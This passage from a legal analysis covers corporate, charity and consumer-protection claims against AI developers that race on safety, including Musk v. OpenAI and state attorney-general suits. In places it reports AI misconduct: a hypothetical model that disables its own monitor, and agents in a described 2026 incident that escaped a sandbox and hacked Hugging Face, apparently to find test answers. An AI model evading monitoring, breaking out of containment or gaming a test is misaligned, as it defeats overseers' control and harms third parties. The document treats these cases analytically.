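Directors lose the protection of the business judgment rule and section 365(b) if they have a personal stake in the decision. Owning shares is usually not enough, because section 365(c) provides that a director's shares don't by themselves create a conflict over the balance unless they would also create one at an ordinary corporation. So the Anthropic co-founders' billions of dollars in shares probably wouldn't lead a court to treat their votes on pace as conflicted, even if a faster release would raise the share price.

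Suppose instead that four of Larkspur's seven directors would each receive a special $50 million bonus if the model came out before the end of the quarter. A court would probably require them to prove that the decision was fair to the company. That test works best for deals with a price, like the share swap in *Oberly*, and a fair release date is much harder to define. The directors might argue that the company did well, since it earned more than it paid the hospital. Larkspur could probably avoid the problem by leaving the vote to the three directors without bonuses.

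A claim of bad faith is more likely to succeed. Bad faith includes knowingly breaking the law and consciously ignoring a known duty. Suppose Larkspur promised in its published safety framework to run three months of tests whenever a model interfered with its monitoring. Breaking that promise would expose Larkspur to a fine under California's SB 53. If the directors compare the fine with $2 billion in sales and release the model without completing the tests, they have chosen to break the law for profit. The business judgment rule does not protect that choice, whatever the company's legal form. The fine would be trivial, but Larkspur could try to recover its $600 million from the directors personally.

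### Failing to oversee safety

Directors can also act in bad faith by not paying attention. Under *Caremark*, a 1996 Court of Chancery decision, they must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to the board, and they must not ignore the problems it reveals.

For years judges dismissed most claims of this kind. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let one go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after three people died in an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium. Inspectors had repeatedly found dirty conditions at the company's plants, and in 2014 it received ten positive tests for listeria. The minutes of that year's board meetings didn't mention listeria, and the only reference to sanitation was a manager's remark in September that an outside audit had gone well. The directors first discussed the outbreak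 in February 2015, two days after Blue Bell began to recall products.

The lower court had dismissed the case because Blue Bell had safety controls, and it thought the stockholder was only complaining that they had worked badly. The Supreme Court disagreed, because none of those controls operated at board level. Blue Bell had no board committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule that managers must report problems. The judges thought this was enough, at a company that made only ice cream, to infer that the directors had not even tried to oversee food safety. Such a failure is disloyal, so a clause excusing carelessness would not cover it. Section 365(c) shouldn't cover it either, because that section concerns failures to balance, not failures to oversee.

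Delaware courts are much less willing to hold directors liable for missing an ordinary business risk than for failing to monitor compliance with laws like the detailed food safety rules Blue Bell had to follow. When the directors of Citigroup failed to foresee its losses on risky mortgages, the Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claim. Larkspur's directors could argue that a strange result in 4 of 200 trials was a business risk too. SB 53 weakens that argument because it gives large developers legal duties about catastrophic risks, which a board can be expected to monitor.

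### The Boeing case

In *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), Jones Day expected lawyers to use *Marchand* against other companies after serious safety failures. Stockholders soon used it against Boeing's directors, and that case is the closest precedent for a claim about racing.

In December 2010 Boeing's rival Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet that would burn less fuel. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, which would have taken years longer than updating the 737, a 1960s design. When American Airlines, a loyal customer, prepared to order hundreds of Airbus jets, Boeing decided to put bigger engines on the 737 instead. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Two of the new 737 Max planes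 crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss the stockholders' oversight claim against Boeing's directors. The stockholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss the subject regularly, and did not require managers to report safety problems. They also alleged that the directors treated the first crash largely as a publicity problem and accepted the managers' assurances that the plane was safe. The claim therefore had two independent grounds, that the directors had set up no system for hearing about safety and that they had ignored a clear warning, the first crash.

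The parties settled two months later. The directors' insurers would pay Boeing $237.5 million, less up to $29.7 million for the stockholders' lawyers, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing (Carrier Management, 2021). Boeing agreed to keep the chief executive and board chair roles separate, publish an annual safety report, and appoint an ombudsperson to hear concerns from employees doing certification work. It also had to add a director with aviation or safety experience, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Judge approves $237.5M Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max*. The law firm Lieff Cabraser calls it the largest cash settlement ever of a *Caremark* claim in Delaware's courts. The payment went to Boeing, not to the victims' families, because the stockholders had sued on the company's behalf.

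The resemblance to an AI race is strong, but the ruling is narrower than it first seems. Zurn had to assume the stockholders' allegations were true, and the case settled before they were tested at trial. She also did not hold that hurrying to match Airbus was a breach. If Boeing's directors had discussed safety every month and then approved the same schedule, the stockholders would have had a much weaker case.

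OpenAI's nonprofit has a Safety and Security Committee that has asked for delays, so it would be hard to accuse its directors of having no oversight system. A claimant would have a better chance of showing that a board ignored warnings. If Larkspur's agents had broken into another company in May, and the board had left the response to managers and approved the next model in June without asking what went wrong, that would look much like Boeing's conduct between the crashes.

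The Boeing stockholders could also point to the company's enormous losses. An AI accident might hurt many people who never find out which model was responsible. In that case, the developer itself would lose little, and in a suit on the company's behalf, the directors can't owe damages for losses the company didn't suffer.

### Deciding Larkspur's case

Larkspur's directors would win most easily if Larkspur were an ordinary corporation. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026) explains that directors of such a corporation may weigh other people's interests only so far as doing so helps stockholders. The sales were a proper reason not to wait, and the directors took the danger seriously enough to question the head of safety. They would probably also have won if they had waited, which is why some of the scholars that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*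 reviews think the PBC form is almost redundant.

As an ordinary PBC, Larkspur would have to consider the hospital's patients as well as its stockholders. Its directors would still win under section 365(b) because they were informed and disinterested, and the release was not waste.

Larkspur's directors would be in more trouble if the company had OpenAI's mission-only rule. Releasing a model that sometimes disables its monitor is plainly a safety issue, so the directors could count the $2 billion only as money for the mission, not as a benefit to stockholders. The minutes don't mention using it for the mission. Staying at the frontier is a permissible reason, so a judge would have to decide, probably after a trial, whether the directors would have made the same choice without the sales. The directors could still invoke section 365(b), which protects decisions about how to balance interests.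 But on safety issues the mission-only rule removes stockholders' interests from the balance, and no court has decided whether the protection still applies.

If Larkspur were a charity, it would have no stockholders, so a judge could more easily believe that the directors wanted the sales to pay for its work. Their greater legal risk would be the special duty in *Oberly* not to threaten the charity's own goals. The safety staff had identified a threat in writing, but they didn't know how serious it was, and the directors responded with extra monitoring. I expect the directors would win narrowly, but would lose if the staff had told them the monitoring would not work.

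### How other facts would change the outcome

No court has ruled on facts like these, so the verdicts in the table are predictions.

| | Ordinary corporation | Ordinary PBC | PBC with the mission-only rule | Charity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **The facts as given** | Directors win | Directors win | Uncertain, probably a trial | Directors probably win |
| **The minutes mention only sales** | Directors win | Uncertain, damages unlikely | Directors probably lose | Uncertain |
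| **The staff want more time but have found nothing worrying** | Directors win | Directors win | Directors probably win | Directors win |
| **The board has no system for hearing about safety** | Directors probably lose | Directors probably lose | Directors probably lose | Directors probably lose |
| **The directors knowingly break SB 53** | Directors probably lose | Directors probably lose | Directors probably lose | Directors probably lose |

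If the minutes mention only sales, the legal form matters most. An ordinary corporation's directors have done nothing unusual. Directors bound by the mission-only rule who knew this duty and voted for the sales anyway have acted in bad faith. A charity's directors would have to show that they wanted the money for the charity's purpose.

Directors of an ordinary PBC must balance stockholders' interests with the public's, so they must give the public some weight. But read literally, section 365(b) protects any director who was informed and disinterested and did not commit waste. It might therefore protect directors who read a safety memo carefully and then disregarded it. *Drakes Landing* doesn't settle this, because the stockholders there never challenged how the directors balanced the competing interests.

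Suppose instead that Larkspur's chief executive received the memo and hid it from the board. If the directors had a working system for safety reports and no reason to suspect him, they would probably not be liable. The claimant would do better to sue the chief executive. The stockholder in *Marchand* likewise sued two Blue Bell executives for knowingly disregarding the contamination.

Even under the mission-only rule, the directors could win if they had a better reason for the release. For example, the rival's model might have no monitoring, and Larkspur's staff might have evidence that forty hospitals will install it next week if Larkspur's isn't available. The directors could then reasonably conclude that waiting would put more patients at risk. Their case would be stronger if they released Larkspur's model only to those hospitals and kept testing it before selling it to anyone else.

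The claim is weakest when a developer races without releasing anything. If Larkspur had merely started its next training run in January instead of April, there might be no worrying test result, accident or loss to the company. Even under the mission-only rule, the claimant would first have to persuade the judge that the date of a training run was a safety issue.

Much of the case against Larkspur depends on a memo its own safety staff wrote. A nervous company might respond by telling staff to raise such concerns only in conversation. That would be risky for the directors as well as for the public, because the stockholder in *Marchand* based his case on what the minutes left out.

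## Who can bring such a claim, and what did Musk's lawsuit settle?

OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but an ordinary member of the public cannot sue it for failing to do so because she lacks standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. A federal court will hear her only if she has suffered an injury of her own that the defendant caused and a ruling could remedy. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a blog post that collects official summaries of this test, notes that it excludes grievances everyone shares. The fear that OpenAI is moving too fast is this kind of grievance, since many people have it and the danger extends to everyone.

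Charity law leaves enforcement to a few people with an official role or a particular interest, for a more practical reason. If every beneficiary could sue, a cancer patient could demand faster AI development while her neighbour demanded a pause, and the charity would have to pay lawyers to answer both.

### Attorneys general and directors

Attorneys general have the clearest right to sue. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians*, the state's Supreme Court allowed trustees to sue as well, partly because an attorney general can't watch every charity. The judges wanted to spare charities "harassing litigation" but expected little of it from trustees, who are few and already responsible for running the charity.

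A director who lost a vote on how fast to develop AI would be a well-informed claimant, since she would have read the safety staff's memo and heard her colleagues' reasons. But she would have to sue those colleagues, and she might need to do so while still on the board. California's rule against self-dealing by charity directors, for example, lets current directors, officers and members sue, as long as they bring the attorney general into the case. The attorney general can also authorize an outsider, called a relator, to sue.

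Musk and Shivon Zilis, another former member of OpenAI, tried to use that rule. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected their claim because both had left OpenAI (*Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). They had also asked California's attorney general for relator status, which would have let them sue, but he had not replied.

### Donors

Donors traditionally had no right to supervise a charity after giving it money. The 1959 edition of the *Restatement of Trusts*, a summary of the law that many judges follow, did not let donors sue unless they had a special interest, but the edition that California courts now use does. In 2005, a California court let a case go ahead from a donor who had funded a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA on the condition that it support basic research. The donor alleged that UCLA had not appointed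 anyone qualified.

In January 2026 Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on that case to hold that Musk could sue as a donor. She also rejected OpenAI's argument that California's rules on who may sue did not apply to it because it was a Delaware nonprofit. OpenAI had its assets and main business in California.

In its motion to avoid a trial, OpenAI (2025) also argued that Musk had not made the cash donations himself. He had given mostly through donor-advised funds. These are accounts at organisations such as Fidelity and Vanguard, which legally own the money but take the donor's advice on where to send it. An appeals court had recently stopped a donor from suing Charles Schwab over the fees on such a fund. Gonzalez Rogers thought Musk's case was different because he was complaining about what a charity did with a gift he had directed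 to it. She reasoned that many charitable gifts would lose someone able to enforce them if donors gave up their rights by using an intermediary.

Her ruling helps donors who want to restrain a developer, but only if they attached a suitable condition to the gift. California courts could also disagree with her, since a federal judge's reading of state law does not bind them.

### Stockholders and the § 367 threshold

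Section 367 of the Delaware Code lets stockholders of a PBC challenge the balance its directors strike only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%, as it is for any company worth more than $100 million.

At Anthropic's offer price of $83, claimants would need 24,097 shares to reach the $2 million threshold. Two hundred people with about $10,000 in shares each could reach it together. At $100 a share they would need 20,000 shares, and at $50 they would need 40,000. A group that barely met the threshold could fall below it if the share price dropped before it filed.

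The special rule for listed companies makes a large difference. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold about 1.68 billion shares. Even if they were the only shareholders, a 2% stake would be 33.6 million shares, worth about $2.8 billion at the offer price.

OpenAI Group has no listed shares, so its stockholders need the full 2% to sue. At the $852 billion valuation in AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), that stake is worth about $17 billion. Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation easily qualify, but hardly any employee could. If OpenAI lists its shares, the threshold will drop to $2 million, and stockholders will be able to sue its directors over the public benefit much more easily.

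Besides meeting the threshold, a stockholder who sues on the company's behalf must generally have owned shares when the directors made the challenged decision. The stockholder must also either ask the board to sue or show that asking would be pointless because the directors could not judge the request fairly. Under the ownership rule, someone who first bought Anthropic shares at the November listing could not bring such a suit over its February decision to drop the promise to pause unilaterally.

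Practical Law's *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (2020) confirms that section 367's ownership threshold covers both claims on the company's behalf and stockholders' individual claims, but the threshold applies only to suits over the balancing duty. A claim that directors failed to oversee safety, like the one against Boeing's board, enforces a different duty, so a stockholder with a single share could presumably bring it. OpenAI's mission-only rule is harder to classify. Its directors could argue that the rule is a special instruction about balancing, which would make the threshold apply, while a claimant could argue that it is a separate command in the certificate.

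Two hundred people worried about AI could meet Anthropic's threshold, but so could one hedge fund that thought the company was being too careful.

### What a claimant could ask for

| Claimant | Possible remedies | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attorney general | An injunction, removal of charity directors, return of charitable assets, new oversight rules | May lack the staff or the will to sue |
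| Charity director | Similar orders on the charity's behalf | Has to sue colleagues, usually while still in office |
| Donor | An order to follow the gift's terms or restore misused money to the charity | Must prove that the gift had terms |
| PBC stockholder | An injunction, damages paid to the company, governance changes in a settlement | Must meet the threshold and overcome the directors' legal protections |

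The most useful remedy against racing would be an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. But an order to "stop racing" would be too vague, because a judge would have to work out the motive behind every date in the company's calendar. A claimant would do better to ask for something specific. At Larkspur, for example, she could ask the judge to forbid the release until the safety staff finish their three months of tests.

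She would also need the order within six days, before the release. A judge can grant a preliminary injunction before trial, but the claimant must show that she is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair. The judge also considers the hardship to each side and the public interest. Federal courts in California let a strong showing on some of these points make up for a weaker one on others. Larkspur's claimant might persuade a judge that an escaped model would cause irreparable harm, but she would struggle to show that she was likely to win, because the directors had discussed the danger for two hours.

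### Musk's case before the trial

Musk sued on 5 August 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of persuading him to fund a charity while planning to turn it into a business. By November his complaint contained 26 claims. Zilis and xAI had joined him as claimants, and he had added Microsoft as a defendant. He also named California's attorney general as a defendant, because the attorney general had not responded to attempts to add him as a claimant.

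On 4 March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused all four parts of Musk's request for a preliminary injunction. He and xAI wanted to stop OpenAI from allegedly telling investors not to fund its rivals. She gave little weight to their main evidence, which was newspaper articles, and xAI had already raised more than $11 billion. They also objected to people holding positions at both Microsoft and OpenAI, but those people had left OpenAI's board before the claimants raised the issue. The self-dealing claim failed for lack of standing.

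Musk's request to stop OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit came closest to succeeding. The judge denied it because she was unsure whether his gifts had created a trust, but she thought an injunction would serve the public if they had. She agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion causes "significant and irreparable harm", and she offered an early trial.

Commentators disagreed about what the judge had held on Musk's standing. Lovely's *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* interpreted her ruling as finding his standing uncertain and signalling that someone with clearer standing could win. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, by a pseudonymous blogger who is not a lawyer, pointed to a footnote in which she found his standing "sufficient as a settlor", meaning as the person who created the trust. Her January 2026 ruling confirmed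 the blogger's reading. This affects how much an attorney general could have added to the case. He could have supplied standing, but if he had relied on Musk's gifts, he would still have had to prove that they created a trust.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees offered the court a brief opposing the conversion. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission and that OpenAI might cut corners on safety without it. Such a brief lets people who could not sue tell a judge what they know. The judge had earlier accepted briefs from the youth group Encode Justice and from Delaware's attorney general.

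OpenAI completed its recapitalization about six months before Musk's case went to trial. A claimant who wanted to delay a model would have even less time, since a developer can release several models in the time this case took to reach a jury.

The January ruling also made public some of Brockman's private notes from 2017. He had written that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him, and that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". The judge thought a jury could read the notes as evidence of intent to deceive. But Musk dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial, Fortune (2026) reported. That left claims for breach of charitable trust, for unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit), and against Microsoft for knowingly helping with the breach.

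In April 2026 Musk also changed his request, asking that OpenAI's alleged gains go to its nonprofit instead of to him. OpenAI (2026) objected that such a claim belonged to the nonprofit and that Musk had no standing to bring it. This was awkward for the charity's supporters, because a donor looks greedy if he seeks the money for himself but may have no right to seek it for the charity.

### The verdict

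The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Nine jurors heard from Musk, Altman, Brockman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, and two of the directors who had tried to fire Altman. The jury was advisory, so the judge would make the final decision.

Musk told the jurors that "it's not OK to steal a charity". His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had given his money without conditions, had supported a for-profit arm himself, and had left when the others would not let him control it. The defence also pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth roughly $200 billion.

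Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up as much as $150 billion to the nonprofit. He also wanted the judge to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and dismantle the for-profit company.

The deciding issue was whether Musk sued in time. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so his claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach before 5 August 2021. Musk said he understood what had happened only when Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion, a deal announced in January 2023. But OpenAI had sent him the proposed terms of its for-profit arm in 2018 and announced the arm in 2019. In September 2020 he complained in a tweet that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", and a defence lawyer pointed to that tweet in comments to The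 American Lawyer (2026).

On 18 May the jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that both claims against OpenAI had been filed too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers was hearing evidence on remedies when they reached their verdict, including testimony from Musk's expert, C. Paul Wazzan, who attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. She accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding and that she would issue a short written ruling.

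Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called it substantive, arguing that Musk had held the claims back to use against a competitor. The time limit serves a purpose, because by 2026 investors had put billions of dollars into OpenAI and witnesses had to remember conversations from a decade earlier. But a finding that Musk sued too late doesn't show that OpenAI had kept its promises.

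The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the judge expected an appeal to be difficult because when the time limit ran out was a question of fact. Appeals courts rarely overturn such findings. Musk would have a better chance with a legal error, such as a wrong instruction to the jury about when the three years began.

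### What the case did not decide

The court dismissed Musk's claims without deciding:

- whether his gifts created a charitable trust
- whether OpenAI, Altman or Brockman breached one
- whether Microsoft knowingly helped them
- whether he could claim money on the nonprofit's behalf
- whether the recapitalization was lawful
- whether the pace of OpenAI's work breached any duty.

The judge had also put a second group of claims aside for later, including antitrust claims against OpenAI and OpenAI's own claims against Musk.

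The verdict does not prevent an attorney general from suing. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so he might still be able to sue over the 2019 transfers. He is unlikely to challenge the recapitalization while OpenAI keeps the promises it made in return for his not objecting. If OpenAI breaks them, he can enforce the agreement and the nonprofit's certificate without having to prove that anyone's donation created a trust.

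The deadline for a claim about racing would also be different, because each hurried release is a new decision and a claimant need not go back to 2019. But someone who complains for years about the same policy, as Musk did about OpenAI's structure, may be too late to challenge it.

### Racing and safety in the record

Each side accused the other of caring too little about AI safety, but the judge repeatedly stopped them from offering evidence on it or arguing about it at length. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that she also refused to let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. She said a federal court might one day hold a trial over whether AI was damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial".

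This limit was sensible because whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts did not depend on how dangerous AI was, and weeks of argument about extinction could have distracted the jury. But it also means the verdict is not evidence about whether OpenAI was careful. A claimant who wanted a court to consider safety would need a claim that depends on it, such as a breach of OpenAI's mission-only rule.

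The trial still produced some useful information, including the Safety and Security Committee chair's testimony about delayed models. *Pretrial Order No. 1* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) required the lawyers to publish admitted exhibits by 3 p.m. each day. Even a losing lawsuit can therefore give attorneys general evidence they might otherwise have had to request.

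OpenAI's founders worried about rivals from the beginning, according to the court papers. In February 2016 Musk wrote to Altman that without the best researchers "we will get whipped by Deepmind", and that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Two months later he called for caution and for spreading control of AI widely. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that the company had restructured because it needed to compete in an expensive race with DeepMind. The two sides were therefore arguing about who should own and control a developer in that race, and neither asked the court to slow the company down.

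### A competitor as claimant

Musk founded xAI in 2023, more than a year before he sued. In February 2025, while his request for an injunction was pending, he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets. The judge thought the bid undermined his claim that transferring the assets would cause irreparable harm. During the trial she called the case a "gigantic irony", since Musk was warning about a for-profit AI company while building one of his own.

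OpenAI also raised the defence of unclean hands, which allows a judge to refuse a remedy to someone who has behaved badly in the same matter. It argued that Musk had tried to hire away its employees to create a rival. The jurors did not consider this defence because they had already found that the claims had been filed too late.

The defence would have been fairer if Musk had sought money for himself. Once he asked for it to go to the nonprofit, refusing a remedy because of his conduct could have hurt the charity and the public it serves. Local News Matters points out that the judge had already separated Musk's motives from whether OpenAI was keeping to its charitable purposes. A jealous rival may still be right about a breach, and few other donors could afford to fight OpenAI for two years.

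A competitor may want remedies that do little for safety. If the judge had dismantled OpenAI's for-profit company, its researchers could have moved to xAI or Anthropic and continued their work at the same speed. An attorney general has no rival model to sell and could ask for a narrower remedy, such as an independent review before each release.

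## How do regulators reach the same conduct through other laws?

In 2026 the attorneys general of Florida and California sued OpenAI and accused it of putting growth ahead of safety. Both relied on laws that forbid any business to deceive its customers or endanger the public. A claimant under these laws can skip some of the hardest steps in a suit against directors. The business judgment rule does not protect a company from the state, and an attorney general can win without showing how the directors balanced different interests or whether the company set its schedule in response to a rival.

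### California's complaint

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking so that the result would be accurate. AI agents running on the models escaped from a testing environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California counts about 700 agents over two and a half days, and that Hugging Face found they had reached five customer datasets. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

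On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on two laws. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI assured the public it kept its experiments under strict control, although for weeks it had ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. The second law concerns public nuisance, which means interfering with a right that a whole community shares, as a factory does when it fouls a town's air. Bonta argues that governments, businesses and ordinary people should not have to pay to protect their computers from OpenAI's experiments.

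Either claim could succeed without the other. If OpenAI had announced every escape the day it happened, it would have deceived nobody, but its tests might still have been a nuisance. If OpenAI had lied about its monitoring but no agent had ever escaped, only the deception claim would remain.

The deception claim may depend largely on incidents that OpenAI did not disclose publicly. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. The undisclosed incidents would matter if OpenAI had led people to believe they knew about all the serious cases. Those incidents may have been minor, however, and a company does not generally have to publish all its failures. Bonta says he can't tell how serious they were, because OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts and other public material.

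Bonta blames the attack on a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This comes close to accusing OpenAI of racing, but the culture is his explanation for the alleged violations, not one of them. Both claims would be just as strong if OpenAI had run the same tests as carelessly with no competitors. Bonta also praises AI's potential benefits to science and the economy, and he treats the rising pace of development as a reason for better safeguards, not as something a court should stop.

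He wants a judge to order OpenAI to end the unlawful practices, remove the nuisance, return any money it obtained improperly, and surrender the profits from its violations. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, adds that each defendant could owe $2,500 for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total depends on what the judge counts as a violation. The two defendants would together owe $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counts once, or $5 billion if each of a million misled Californians counts.

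An order to remove the nuisance could slow OpenAI more than a fine would. For example, a judge might forbid further hacking tests until OpenAI proved that its testing environments were sealed and that someone was watching them. OpenAI would then have to build that work into the schedule for every new model, while its rivals would not.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

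This is a reasonable objection to California's choice of defendant, since other developers' models have also broken into outside systems, but it is weaker as a legal defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its two tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios then, but the judges held that an entire industry can be too slow to take precautions. That was not a nuisance case, but the reasoning suits a race, in which each developer can point to the others' low standards.

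### Why California didn't need the 2025 agreement

California also supervises the OpenAI Foundation as a charity, and it obtained safety commitments from OpenAI in an agreement before the recapitalization. Bonta's complaint is based instead on the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and its opening allegations mention neither the agreement nor OpenAI's charitable mission. A broken commitment might help him show that OpenAI acted unfairly, but neither claim requires one.

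In September 2025, after deaths linked to chatbots, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it, according to Value The Markets' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*.

General law has practical advantages, though. The agreement binds only the Foundation, whereas Bonta can sue the Group directly for an unfair practice. He also doesn't have to find out whether the Group's directors considered stockholders when they approved a test, as he would under the mission-only rule. If he won, he could use the result against Google or Meta, which have made no such agreement. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, he is watching whether the wider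 industry complies with consumer protection and other general laws.

Suing the Foundation is awkward for an official who is supposed to protect its assets, because any penalty it paid would leave less money for its charitable purpose. A judge could reduce the problem by making the Group pay most of the penalty, but the Foundation's shares in the Group would still lose some value.

The suit also won't satisfy the critics who want Bonta to enforce the agreement. A coalition that includes the Economic Security Project asked him to review whether the Foundation was keeping its commitments, and to have an independent valuer assess its assets, before OpenAI sells shares to the public. A judge could decide that OpenAI's tests were dangerous without considering the Foundation's commitments or the value of its assets.

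### Florida and the "AI arms race"

Five months earlier, on 1 June, Florida had become the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is about ChatGPT, not experimental agents. Attorney General James Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as reliable and safe for teenagers even though the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged vulnerable people to harm themselves and helped others plan violence. He sued under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and, like Bonta, asked the court to end a public nuisance.

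Uthmeier attributes the harm to OpenAI's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race and amass large fortunes". He also alleges that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on its users' conversations partly to advance in that race. But the race is again a motive, and a company that misleads parents about a chatbot breaks the same law whatever its reason for doing so.

Florida, unusually, quotes OpenAI's mission as an example of the company's marketing. If OpenAI tells customers that it exists to benefit humanity and that safety is therefore "core to our mission", the state can argue that they bought ChatGPT on that understanding. Consumer law could give a mission statement some legal force even if the company's charter contains no public benefit. However, courts usually find such broad aspirations too vague to mislead anyone. The state has a better chance with specific advertising claims, such as OpenAI's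 claim to parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers.

Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". It alleges that he directed safety policy, chose which features went into production and profited from the results. In a stockholders' suit, Altman could invoke the business judgment rule and Delaware's protections for directors of public benefit corporations. Consumer law generally lets a state hold an executive liable for a deception he took part in or controlled. Florida would still need to connect Altman to particular advertisements or features, because a chief executive doesn't approve everything a large company publishes. If it succeeded, other chief executives would have a personal reason to wait for the safety staff before releasing a model.

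By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT. The company had replied in October that it had built protections for children into the product and would keep improving it. This reply may persuade a judge that no further orders are necessary, but it does not establish what OpenAI knew when it ran the advertisements.

Other states invoked the same kinds of law after the Hugging Face attack. In August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues wrote to Altman that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. They told him to preserve the company's records and to stop all internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking, until OpenAI showed that it could run them safely. Alabama, whose attorney general had signed the letter, opened its own investigation later that month.

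The demand to stop testing could have backfired, because OpenAI uses such tests to find out how dangerous a model is. If OpenAI had stopped the tests but kept training at full speed, it would have satisfied the attorneys general while knowing less about its models. A safer demand would have been to pause training stronger models until OpenAI could test them securely.

### How SB 53 makes a safety framework binding

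Consumer law applies to a developer's safety promises only if they mislead someone. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of those promises binding even if they mislead no one. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies in full to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework.

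The framework has to cover catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in one incident. It must describe:

- how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, and what it does then
- how it uses outside evaluators
- how it protects unreleased models from theft
- how it manages the risks of using its own models internally.

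SB 53 lets the developer choose its own rules, including where to set its thresholds, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks them, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework.

Under SB 53, a developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Suppose Larkspur's framework requires a biological weapons check before every release. A rival releases a model on Monday. Larkspur removes the requirement on Tuesday, releases its own model on Wednesday, and explains the change three weeks later. Read literally, SB 53 may allow this. Larkspur would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments with the model, so the public could notice the missing check, but only after the release. A developer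 also complies with its framework when it uses an exception the framework already contains, such as the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that allows weaker safeguards when a rival drops its own.

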